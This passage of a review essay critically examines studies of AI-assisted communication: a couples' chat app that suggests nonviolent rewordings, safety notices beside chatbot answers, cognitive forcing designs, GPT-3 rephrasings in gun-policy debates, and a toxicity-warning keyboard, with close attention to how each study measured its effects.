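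Participants also gave a median acceptance score of 5 to the discussion without pop-ups, which had no intervention to accept. They may have been rating the chat app or the experience of taking part, or expressing goodwill towards the researchers. The empathetic guide's score of 6 therefore looks less impressive than it would on its own. The basic reminder's median was no higher than the median without an intervention.

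The scale for "behavioral and interaction changes" averages seven ratings, shown here in shortened form:

| Item | Whose behaviour |
|---|---|
| My verbal aggression became less severe | Own |
| My verbal aggression became less frequent | Own |
| My partner's verbal aggression became less severe | Partner's |
| My partner's verbal aggression became less frequent | Partner's |
| We communicated more effectively than in earlier, similar conflicts | Both |
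| I became better at saying what I need | Own |
| I am satisfied with the balance of give and take when we communicate | Both |

An average of 5.00 on this scale is a total of 35 points, and 5.71 is a total of 40. The last three items could account for all five extra points, so a participant's average could rise from 5.00 to 5.71 without any change in the four aggression ratings. Chan and colleagues do not report those four ratings separately.

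The partner's ratings could have been especially useful because the partner receives the messages. If a woman reports being less aggressive, her partner's ratings can support or contradict her account. Averaging his ratings of her with his ratings of himself loses that check. Researchers studying suggested rewording in political chats have made better use of the other person's ratings.

The four items on aggression also don't specify what participants should compare the discussion with. They might have compared it with the previous session or a typical fight at home. The median was already 5.00 after the discussion without pop-ups, so people were inclined to report improvement before the app had intervened.

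Couples probably argue more gently when they know researchers are studying them. Foster and colleagues filmed 239 couples at home as they discussed one partner's recent job loss, then asked each person how the other's behaviour compared with how they usually acted in difficult conversations. About half noticed no difference in how unpleasant or self-centred their partner was. Among the rest, people who reported less of this behaviour than usual outnumbered those who reported more by over three to one.

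The questionnaire may not have distinguished well between different kinds of change. Its 18 items had an overall internal consistency of .95, which Chan and colleagues call excellent. A value that high is desirable in a scale that measures one thing, but these items were meant to measure acceptance, perceived effectiveness, behaviour, mindset and relationship quality.

Internal consistency rises with the number of items, so converting it into an average correlation between items makes scales of different lengths easier to compare. The standard formula gives about 0.51 for the whole questionnaire and 0.45 for the six items on "cognitive and emotional shifts", which had an internal consistency of .83. Items from different scales correlated at roughly 0.50, so these six items were no more closely related to each other than items from different scales were.

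The changes may really go together, since a couple who stop insulting each other may also understand each other better and feel closer. Or participants may have formed one general impression of the evening and given similar answers to every question. The reliability figure fits both explanations, and 31 people are too few for a more detailed statistical analysis to distinguish them.

The mindset scores undermine one of the paper's main conclusions, that the neutral guide changed what people said but not how they felt. The neutral guide scored significantly higher than no pop-ups on behaviour but not on mindset. However, its median mindset score was 5.83, against 6.00 for the empathetic guide, and this difference was not significant. Two guides can work about equally well even when only one scores significantly higher than no pop-ups.

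Social desirability may also have inflated the scores, since participants rated their own aggression soon after seeing pop-ups about it. Expectations can change behaviour as well. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes a typing study in which researchers led people to believe that they were testing a research-based keyboard. This belief improved both their ratings of the keyboard and their measured performance. So even if insults did fall, this might be partly because participants knew what the researchers hoped to find.

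The name "Behavioral and interaction changes" is misleading for a set of ratings like this, and "self-rated improvement" would be more accurate. In the results, Chan and colleagues first write that participants "reported" greater improvements, but a few sentences later they write that guidance "significantly reduces" verbal aggression. The questionnaire supports only the first statement.

### What the stored messages could show

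*SpeakSoftly* gives no counts of aggressive, revised or skipped messages for any condition, although Twitter's log shows that such counts are possible. The SpeakSoftly researchers had the chat histories on a university server, and the app must have recognised successful revisions, because it awarded points for them.

The researchers see Nonviolent Communication as a gradual process of understanding, so they wanted to measure more than whether an argument ended. For privacy, participants used invented names, Google did not keep the messages or train models on them, and couples could take any real conflict elsewhere.

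Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, and it helps explain why so few people completed the real-life phase. But it doesn't explain the lack of counts from the simulated phase. Participants in that phase had agreed to the use of their data and had left out topics they didn't want to discuss, and the number of skipped messages would reveal nothing about any couple's private life.

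The messages could also show whether users wrote revisions in their own words, as the researchers say they did. One participant reported never copying suggestions exactly. But *SpeakSoftly* prints two examples of revised messages, one matching the entire suggestion and the other matching the first sentence of a two-sentence suggestion. The researchers paraphrased the examples to protect participants, so the originals may have matched less closely.

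One of those examples also raises doubts about what the app counted as aggression. The app held the message "You just don't want to reply to me, that's all it is", which many people would consider an expression of hurt, not abuse. The researchers report no test of the model's accuracy, so human readers would need to check even a count of held messages.

Trained readers could test whether aggression fell by rating every message from the simulated phase without knowing which condition it came from. Psychologists already do this with recorded conversations. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, three trained coders rated how much each person blamed their partner, on a scale from 1 to 9. Williamson and colleagues trained their coders for ten hours a week over three months and had two people code a fifth of the videos to check that they agreed. The app's language model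 would be a poor rater because it wrote the suggestions and would probably rate any message that copied them favourably.

The main result would be the number of aggressive messages that reached the partner. Counting aggressive drafts would also help, if the app saved them all. If sent messages became gentler but drafts stayed as harsh, the app would be working as a filter, and the benefit might disappear when couples stopped using it. Gentler drafts would suggest that people had learned something, or at least were trying to avoid the pop-up. Drafts are less reliable evidence, though, because some users may have wanted points, and one reported typing harsh messages to see what the app would suggest.

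Researchers would need to report both the number of aggressive messages and their share of all messages. The neutral guide's printed example is about 130 words in English and would take roughly half a minute to read. A few such pop-ups in a 16-minute discussion leave less time for typing, so the number of insults could fall just because people sent fewer messages.

The analysis should compare each couple with itself and adjust for the topic and order of the discussions. With 16 couples, an effect would have to be fairly large, about 0.75 standard deviations of the within-couple change, for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The analysis also couldn't separate the effect of the pop-ups from the effect of having the discussion without them first. The researchers would need a new study for that, in which some couples have the discussion with pop-ups first.

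### Why real conflicts favoured the neutral guide

In the real-life phase, participants described the neutral guide as more practical, although most people ranked the empathetic guide as more effective overall. Five participants said the empathetic guide's longer text was easy to ignore in an intense argument. One said, "I may not have the patience to read long texts", and found the neutral guide quicker to take in.

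Chan and colleagues instead argue that the empathetic suggestions weren't much longer, but that their emotional language took more effort to process. Strong emotions already occupy part of a person's working memory, so someone in the middle of a real fight would have less capacity left to process that language. The researchers didn't measure this effort, and they don't report measuring the length of the suggestions. The printed example from the empathetic guide has about 160 words, some 30 more than the neutral one. The difference is modest, as the researchers say, but both texts are too long to absorb at a glance while angry.

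The real conflicts in the study were probably milder than many that couples have. Participants rated them 13.2 on average for intensity on a 21-point scale, only about one point above the simulated conflicts. Three participants pointed out that people in a heated argument are unlikely to move to a separate app, and couples could keep sensitive conflicts off the app. If users lost patience with long advice in these conflicts, they would probably lose it sooner in more intense ones.

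The researchers suggest that a future app could give warm, detailed advice at calmer moments and switch to brief, neutral advice as insults become more frequent. Two participants in the study, which ran between June and September 2025, complained that the suggestions became repetitive. Newer models may have largely fixed this, but using a better model wouldn't show whether tone or length was the problem. Researchers could test that by giving couples short and long versions of both guides during real conflicts and recording how often people revise their messages or press "skip".

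## Safety notices beside a chatbot's answers

Most major chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, meant to get people to check an answer before acting on it. The SpeakSoftly researchers could have counted insults in their stored conversations, but a survey of older Chinese adults has no similar record of whether people checked answers, because participants looked at pictures of a chatbot instead of using one.

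### What the older adults saw

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, surveyed 200 people aged 60 or over in mainland China, recruited at community centres, in clinic waiting rooms and in groups on the messaging app WeChat. Half of them, chosen at random, saw screenshots of an ordinary chatbot, and the other half saw the same screenshots with safety cues under each answer. Everyone read two exchanges, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and daytime tiredness.

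The cues appeared together. The first was a row of labels under the word "source", such as "authoritative source A", which did not refer to any real source. Below it, a short panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuited to the reader's circumstances, and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals where appropriate.

After each exchange, participants rated statements from 1 to 7. Three statements measured their intention to verify the answer: whether they would cross-check it elsewhere, prefer authoritative sources, and consult a professional or experienced person before acting. Others measured how much they would rely on the answer and how trustworthy they found the chatbot. A short quiz tested whether they understood the answer.

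| Measure | Ordinary screenshots | With safety cues | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Usability and readability (1–7) | 5.40 | 5.39 | −0.07 (−0.25 to 0.12) |
| Comprehension (0–8) | 6.32 | 6.33 | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.16) |
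| Opened a source panel | 27% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |

The cues had a moderate effect on intention to verify (d = 0.50) and did not noticeably harm comprehension. But both answers were simple and cautious, so the quiz didn't test whether a notice would distract people from a harder answer.

Some of the rise in intention may come from participants repeating the notice's advice. The notice advised people to check authoritative sources and consult professionals, and the questionnaire then asked whether they intended to do so. Participants could have agreed out of politeness, or because they thought the researchers were testing whether they had read the notice. A third of them also had help from a relative or an interviewer, which may have made it more awkward to disagree. Among the 134 who completed the survey alone, the estimated effect was somewhat smaller (0.22), and the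 interval included zero.

Yu and colleagues also subtracted intention to verify from intention to rely and called the result a "trust calibration index". The index moved in the direction they hoped for, but its name is misleading. Trust is well calibrated when people trust right answers more than wrong ones, and this survey contained no wrong answers. The index would have improved just as much if the cues had made people doubt every answer, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

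### Why screenshots can't measure checking

Participants had no trip to plan and no real sources to open, so they could only report what they would do with such an answer. People act on some of their intentions but not all. Participants also saw the notice just twice, whereas a regular user would see it hundreds of times and might stop reading it.

The survey recorded one action, which was whether people in either group clicked on "source information" below the questions to open a short panel. More people did so after seeing the cues (42% against 27%), and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03 without adjustment). However, 30% of the group with cues had been to college, compared with 14% of the other group. After the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics, the interval around the estimate included no effect.

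Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about whether people check answers, because the panel contained nothing that could confirm or correct the answer. Yu and colleagues sensibly treat the click as a sign of curiosity. An experiment on checking needs sources that people can open and some wrong answers they can catch.

### Making people think first

Researchers studied reliance on AI advice before modern chatbots existed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

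Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three others were "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting the advice. In one, people chose an ingredient first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click to see it.

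When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% of the time with the forcing designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

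*To Trust or to Think* is well known for reporting that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. Participants rated how much they would like to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with the simple ones, and rated their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant, although participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

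The evidence for the trade-off is largely correlational. Lower trust and liking went with better performance when the AI was wrong, but this may reflect differences between people more than differences between designs. A sceptical person would probably distrust the AI and catch its errors whichever design they used. Using ratings to choose between persuasive messages has the same weakness. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from one another in ratings or performance, so the experiment can't show that the least popular one worked best.

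The results fit the trade-off better when the sample is split by whether people enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who do, the forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%, trust from 3.89 to 3.56, and liking from 3.75 to 3.44. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant, and neither trust nor liking fell.

Designs that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk.

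### What people do with a chatbot's answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested notices on advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions and estimate the contents of jars in photographs. Participants answered alone, saw the advice, then answered again, so the researchers could see whether they moved towards good or bad advice.

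Some participants saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice, while others saw uncertain words highlighted or got advice that left them to work out the final answer. These interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally also reduced reliance on right advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions.

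The experiment measured whether people corrected bad advice, but not whether they looked anything up, because the researchers had chosen tasks that a search engine couldn't solve. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) logged whether people looked things up. They gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer that included links, and provided a Google search panel. Half the AI answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

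The diagram reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. (The link figures may be clicks per 100 questions, because one interval for link clicks elsewhere in the paper extends to 103%.) The red shading had no significant effect on checking, but it increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The single score affected neither checking nor agreement, though it made people less confident in their own answers.

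None of the displays significantly changed the share of questions people got right, which ranged from 62% to 66%. They also didn't change people's final ratings of the system. A researcher who had only those ratings would have concluded that the displays made no difference.

The diagram may mainly have reduced searches that people didn't need. Those who saw it searched the web on about 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, and the second figure is close to the overall rate without any display. They still agreed with 52% of the wrong answers, the same share as people who saw no uncertainty information.

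Many people's checking habits seem to depend little on the answer they are given. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Eighty-two people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every question, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. The study did not test a safety notice, but its results suggest that one might do little for people who always check, and would have to break a habit in those who never do.

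People's own accounts are more encouraging. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, which could include people who check one answer in fifty. Only 39 people said they never did. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Yazan and colleagues' participants had only a £0.10 bonus per question at stake, and some of the 63 consulted another AI or questioned the chatbot further.

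Click logs can also overstate how well people do, because opening a source shows uptake but doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people whose answers came with references spent longer on their first task and clicked more, but there was no evidence that they noticed invalid references. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, consulting more AI sources predicted accuracy, but opening more ordinary web pages did not.

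### What lower ratings mean

Trust among the older adults fell from 5.39 to 5.20, but they were rating the chatbot, so the drop is not evidence that they disliked the notice. One of the four items asked about the risk that the chatbot was misleading, and people who had just read that the answer might be incomplete had good reason to rate that risk higher. Usability and readability ratings, which included overall satisfaction, hardly changed. Yu and colleagues did not ask whether participants would keep the notice, so it is unknown whether they accepted it.

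Lower trust is harmful if it leads people to reject good advice. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The benefit of caution therefore depends on how often the AI errs. A rough calculation from Buçinca and colleagues' results illustrates this.

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often with the forcing designs than with the simple designs. Overall accuracy was almost the same (57% against 56%), which implies that accuracy was about 5 points lower with the forcing designs when the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong on 5% of questions instead of 25%, the same gains and losses would have reduced overall accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss could easily be chance, so this calculation only illustrates how a useful intervention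 could become harmful as AI improves.

Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

Users who dislike the notice may also switch it off or move to a chatbot without one. None of these experiments gave people that choice over weeks of ordinary use.

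A warning about errors should make people more cautious, which is the argument for treating lower trust as a sign of success. Yazan and colleagues found that people with less trust in chatbots were more likely to check other sources. But they measured people's general trust after the task and did not try to change it, so their result doesn't show that lowering someone's trust with a notice will make that person check more.

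People can rate a chatbot highly while rarely checking its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), satisfaction with several chatbots was mostly above 4.0, but people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

A small initial loss of trust might also prevent a larger one later. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a single chatbot answer, then revealed whether it was correct. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 0.41 points on a five-point scale if the indicator had shown low confidence and 0.57 points if it had shown high confidence. This difference offers some support for honest warnings, although trust that starts lower also has less room to fall.

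A low rating often indicates neither harm nor success. Of the three interventions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, and it also worsened people's opinions. By contrast, the diagram that Villavicencio and colleagues tested changed how much people checked but not how they rated the system.

People may also dislike the wording. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) gave low ratings to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", which mostly told them what they already knew. They preferred notices that directly advised them to "double-check for accuracy". A company could reasonably choose the second wording to avoid annoying people, but their preference is not evidence that this wording makes them check more.

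The older adults saw sound answers, so their small loss of trust was, if anything, slightly harmful. It might have helped them if the answers had been wrong.

A safety notice should lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones, but Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is hard to achieve. They assigned high or low confidence indicators to answers regardless of whether the answers were correct. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers with high indicators at 3.77 out of 5 and those with low indicators at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings as much as correctness did. Its effect was similar for right and wrong answers. A warning can help people tell the two apart if it appears mainly beside wrong answers, but a standing notice appears beside every answer.

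## Suggested rewording in political chats and on a phone keyboard

A reworded message reaches a recipient who can judge it without having seen the pop-up that prompted it, whereas a notice beside a chatbot's answer mainly affects the person reading it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, collected recipients' judgments in an experiment on arguments about gun control. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *Key to Kindness*, tested a phone keyboard that warned people about toxic messages, then interviewed some of them. Both experiments took place in late 2022, so their technology is several generations old.

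### Opponents on gun policy

Argyle and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who thought the laws were about right or too strict. Each pair argued by text on a chat site built for the study. In about two-thirds of the pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020.

The assistant held that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message in every other turn. It offered three rewordings in random order, each using a different technique from research on listening. The writer could send one of them, edit any of them or send the original. If someone had typed "Background checks won't stop a single criminal", the choices might have looked like this:

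| Technique | Purpose | Rewording (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Repeat the other person's main point, to show that the writer has understood it | "You think background checks would keep guns from dangerous people. I don't think they'd stop criminals." |
| Validation | Accept that the other person may hold a different view, without agreeing with it | "I can tell this matters to you. I just don't think background checks would stop criminals." |
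| Politeness | Make the same point more courteously | "I'm not sure background checks would really stop criminals." |

The assistant suggested rewordings whatever the tone of the message, so most of its suggestions were for ordinary political talk. The chats were fairly civil. Even people in pairs without an assistant rated their conversation at about three-quarters of the maximum score or higher.

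Afterwards, both people in each pair answered a survey. Five items covered the quality of the conversation, including whether they "felt heard and understood" by their partner. Four covered democratic reciprocity, a willingness to respect political opponents in general, with items such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation". The survey also repeated the earlier questions about gun policy.

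### How many suggestions people used

Argyle and colleagues report that participants were offered 2,742 rewordings and accepted 1,798, or two-thirds. A press release from BYU, where several of the researchers worked, instead gives 2,742 as the number accepted.

However, both counts are probably double the true numbers. The researchers analysed the tone of every message that a rewording had replaced, and found only 899 such messages, exactly half of 1,798. The number of chats that lasted long enough for each prompt also implies about 1,300 prompts, roughly half of 2,742. Perhaps the researchers counted each prompt once for each person in the pair. The share accepted would be two-thirds either way.

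That is about double the 31% uptake of Twitter's prompt, but the two figures aren't comparable. Twitter's users had to write any revision themselves, and they were replying in public to something that had annoyed them. Participants in the gun-policy experiment could send a ready-made rewording to a stranger, in a study they had agreed to join.

The accepted rewordings covered the same topics as the originals but contained more positive emotion, hedging, agreement and acknowledgement. The comparison is unusually direct because the chat site had saved the message each writer was about to send. But it mostly confirms that GPT-3 followed its instructions. Whether the new wording helped depends on how the other person received it.

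### What the other person noticed

People whose partner received at least one prompt rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in control chats did. Their respect for political opponents was 2.5 points higher. On a five-point scale, these differences would be 0.16 and 0.10 points.

Those figures leave out about one in seven of the assisted chats, which ended before the first prompt. If the assistant had no effect on those chats, its effect across all assisted pairs would be roughly 3.4 points on conversation quality and 2.1 on respect, which are closer to the intention-to-treat figures a platform would need. The effects were largest between people who disagreed most at the start, but this finding is less certain because the researchers didn't assign people to levels of disagreement.

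People who had the assistant did not rate the conversation any higher than the control group did, so a study that questioned only them would have found no improvement in the conversation. The rewordings aimed to make the other person feel understood, and the users' partners had no such help, which Argyle and colleagues think is why only the partners rated the conversation higher. Users did report more respect for political opponents, and the increase was about as large as their partners'.

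The partner's rating would have been better evidence than the user's even if both had improved. The user had seen a tutorial on the assistant and then up to four pop-ups with more considerate versions of their own words, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear. Someone who has just sent several considerate messages is also likely to remember the chat as considerate. The partner saw only the messages, much like a person in a control chat, so social desirability should have affected those two people's ratings about equally. The assistant was also meant to make the partner feel understood, and the partner's rating measured that directly. Argyle and colleagues reported the partners' ratings separately, unlike the SpeakSoftly researchers.

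Recipients' judgments can also show where a model's criteria for a good message differ from other people's. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) had 600 people in India and the United States review and write comments on threads about Islamophobia and homophobia. The language model seemed to give politeness more weight than participants did in judging which comments were constructive. An automatic politeness score would not have shown this difference.

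A partner's rating reflects everything the assistant did, including slowing the writer down. Because the control chats had no pop-ups, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the rewording from the benefit of the pause. Adding a group with a pause but no suggested rewordings would have helped to separate them.

The ratings may also depend on the partner not knowing about the assistant. Earlier research suggests that people think less of a message when they believe AI helped write it. If a platform offered rewordings to everybody, recipients would soon suspect that messages had been reworded, and the 4-point effect might shrink.

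Views on gun policy moved slightly during the conversations, but Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that they moved more with the assistant than without it. This makes it unlikely that people became more respectful because the other side had persuaded them. The researchers find the result reassuring, since an assistant that rewrites political messages could also be used to persuade people. The reassurance is limited, because few people change their minds about guns over a dozen messages, and a platform's users might send AI-worded messages for years.

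When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the benefits had lasted. That is unsurprising after one short chat, and the researchers suggest that lasting effects would need continued use.

### Whether more suggestions work better

The effect on partners' respect for opponents was 2.5 points when the user received at least one prompt and about 6 points when the user received all four. This difference alone doesn't show that each extra prompt helps. The magazine Nautilus describes the people with the assistant as divided into groups that received more or less of it, which makes it sound as if the experiment assigned people different numbers of prompts.

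But the researchers did not assign anyone to a dose. They intended every assisted chat to last for four prompts, and only 44% of participants were in chats that did. In the other chats, one person left early, so the dose was how long the pair kept talking.

Argyle and colleagues compared long assisted chats with control chats of the same length, because friendly pairs probably talk for longer and a comparison with shorter chats would be misleading. This comparison is fair as long as the assistant didn't influence who stayed. About the same share of people reached full length with the assistant as without it, which is encouraging. But the pop-ups could still have changed which kinds of people stayed, by driving away some irritable writers while holding the interest of others.

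Even if the comparison is fair at every length, the extra suggestions may not have caused the larger effect. Suppose the first suggestion raises the partner's score by 6 points in half of the pairs and has no effect in the other half, and later suggestions add nothing. If the unaffected pairs leave after the first suggestion, the average effect will be 3 points among pairs with at least one suggestion and 6 points among pairs with four, so the later suggestions will appear to help even though they did nothing.

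David Wingate, one of the researchers, said in BYU's press release that conversations went better "the more often the rephrasings were used". The number of rephrasings used is weaker evidence for such a claim than the length of the chat, because people choose whether to accept a suggestion, and cooperative people probably accept more of them. The researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning users to receive either one prompt or four in chats of equal length.

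### From what recipients say to what they do

Later experiments with newer models have measured behaviour instead of ratings. In *Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025), 482 people chatted with a partner who either shared their views or did not, then played a cooperation game designed to measure trust. Some received suggestions that fitted their own views and style, and in this group the gap in cooperation between like-minded and opposing partners widened. Others received suggestions in a style suited to whether their partner agreed with them, and they cooperated with opponents as much as with people on their own side.

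Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, recorded whom people chose to talk to. In July and August 2025, 557 Americans discussed divisive topics in groups of three or four, in four three-minute rounds. After each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one. About two-thirds of them received one of two kinds of suggested message from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Individual suggestions argued firmly for the user's own position, while relational suggestions also considered the other members' opinions and looked for common ground.

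People used the individual version more. It supplied 45% of the messages in its groups, compared with 37% for the relational version. But only the relational version made the groups more mixed. The correlation between the opinions of people in the same group fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds, while it stayed level or rose slightly without AI. With the individual version, the average opinions of different groups drifted apart faster than without AI. So the version people used more was the worse choice for keeping opponents talking.

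The relational version also made messages more polite, less toxic and more positive (by 0.136 on an automatic scale from −1 to 1). Most of this came from the suggested texts, which people nearly always sent unedited. The messages people wrote themselves also became slightly more positive (by 0.047), perhaps because people copied the style of the suggestions or because others in the group were being nicer. A quarter of the people with the relational version never used a suggestion.

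In May 2026 the researchers added 154 people who received no suggestions, only an instruction that stayed on the screen, telling them to acknowledge others' points, look for common ground and be cooperative. Their messages were slightly more positive (by 0.036) than those of people with no help, but their groups did not become more mixed. This suggests that ready-made wording has an effect that advice doesn't. This comparison is less reliable than the others, though, because the new group took part almost a year later and the researchers couldn't randomise people between it and the original groups.

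People's choice of whom to talk to is better evidence than a rating, since they don't have to describe their feelings or guess what the researchers want. But the choice is harder to interpret. People may have changed groups because they were bored or misunderstood the switching procedure, and Huq and colleagues did not ask them why. Strangers in a chat room can also leave much more easily than relatives or colleagues.

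Neither experiment repeated the gun-policy study with a current model or took place on a live platform, where users have other things to do. On a live platform, suggested rewording might improve messages but lead people to send fewer of them. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, found this trade-off with a different tool, AI summaries of discussions on simulated social media. Huq and colleagues' participants sent more messages with AI than without it, but they were in a half-hour study.

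### A keyboard that flags toxic messages

The keyboard in *Key to Kindness* ran what people typed through Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. When the toxicity score passed 60%, the keyboard warned that the message "may be considered inappropriate" and asked the writer to revise it, but did not suggest any wording. A keyboard works in every app, so the same tool could cover public posts and private chats.

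In December 2022, 575 adults in the UK used it on their phones to answer six provocative threads. Three imitated WhatsApp and contained invented quarrels with a partner or relatives. The other three imitated Twitter and paired real BBC News posts with inflammatory replies. Warner and colleagues randomly assigned people to a control group without warnings or to one of eight versions, which combined three choices:

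- The warning appeared either during typing or after the writer pressed send.
- It either left the writer free to continue or disabled the keyboard or the send button for 30 seconds.
- It either gave a general message or also showed the toxicity score as a percentage.

Only 165 people wrote anything the classifier flagged, although the researchers had chosen the threads to provoke them. Between the warning and sending, toxicity scores fell by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the control group they fell by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. Of 203 flagged messages, 125 (62%) were below the threshold when people sent them.

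All eight versions reduced toxicity, and showing the percentage made no detectable difference. The least effective combination was a warning after pressing send that people could dismiss at once. It left final toxicity scores about 0.15 higher than either a 30-second wait at the same point or a banner during typing that didn't lock the keyboard. That banner worked about as well as the versions that made people wait.

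The banner may be less effective than it appears, because the classifier scored messages after every word. Someone typing "I hate you having to work so late" would trigger the banner at "I hate you", and the score would drop when they finished the sentence. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that half-written messages can cause false alarms. These would also make the warning look effective, because finishing the sentence would look like correcting an insult.

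Unfinished sentences are also a reason to doubt the researchers' finding that people were much more likely to revise after pressing send than while typing. The researchers counted any change in the toxicity score as a revision, and the score of almost every message flagged mid-sentence would change as the person finished writing it. One would therefore expect more revisions during typing, and the paper may have the direction reversed. Interviewees also said it was easier to change a message while they were still writing it.

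Warner and colleagues conclude that the warnings worked in both public and private settings. The evidence for public settings is weak, because only 26 of the 165 people were flagged in a Twitter thread. Final toxicity scores did not differ significantly between the two settings, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1.

As in Twitter's own experiment, the classifier that triggered the warnings also scored the results, and it could miss subtler abuse. One interviewee said people had abused him without swearing, and "they just got to carry on saying whatever they liked". The participants were also replying to imaginary relatives, so they had no real grievance, which probably made it easier to back down.

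### Why people objected

The researchers interviewed 17 people who had triggered a warning, including some who had made their message more toxic afterwards. All 17 saw value in a moment to reflect. One said the 30-second wait gave him time to think about a message he would otherwise have sent instantly, and another felt guilty when the banner appeared and reread what he had written.

Many objected that the keyboard couldn't understand context, especially among friends. One described a chat with a friend whose partner had cheated, in which heavy swearing was a way to show sympathy. Others expected the keyboard to misread jokes. Some would put up with mistakes, and one woman said she would rather get an occasional unnecessary warning than no warnings at all.

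Interviewees also raised objections that would apply even if the keyboard were perfectly accurate. They called it "nannying" and "a little bit big brothery", and asked who decided what was inappropriate. One admitted trying to avoid triggering the warning again, but didn't see why he should water himself down to make his point. The researchers see this kind of change in wording as both the purpose of the tool and a possible threat to free expression. It is impossible to tell from a lower toxicity score whether someone thought better of an insult or gave up on a fair complaint.

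Privacy worried people most in private chats. One man said he would send his mother his bank card details, but not if someone was recording them. Chats also move faster than public posts, so interruptions are more annoying there. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, a tool has to check them on the phone itself, where people may type things they never intend to send.

Several interviewees wrote out their anger in full and then deleted it, a habit that Warner and colleagues call "phantom messages". Software that warns people while they type has to scan these unsent drafts, but software that waits until they press send does not. The banner reduced toxicity without making people wait, but because it appeared during typing, it was also one of the most intrusive designs.

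Some interviewees worried about how the keyboard would affect their relationships. One said that if someone suddenly became polite during an argument, she would suspect that the keyboard was responsible and the politeness wasn't real. Another said he would take an insult more seriously if he knew the sender had ignored a warning. The keyboard experiment had no real recipients, so it couldn't test either reaction. The partners in the gun-policy experiment could have reacted in these ways only if they knew about the assistant.

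*Key to Kindness* concludes that people have a positive attitude towards such tools. "Conditionally positive" would be fairer, as many interviewees wanted limits on what the keyboard flagged or assurances about their data. Seventeen interviews are also too few to show how common either attitude is, and the study did not give all 575 participants a scale for rating acceptance. Only six of the interviewees had used a version with the 30-second wait, so some complaints about waiting came from people who had only imagined it.

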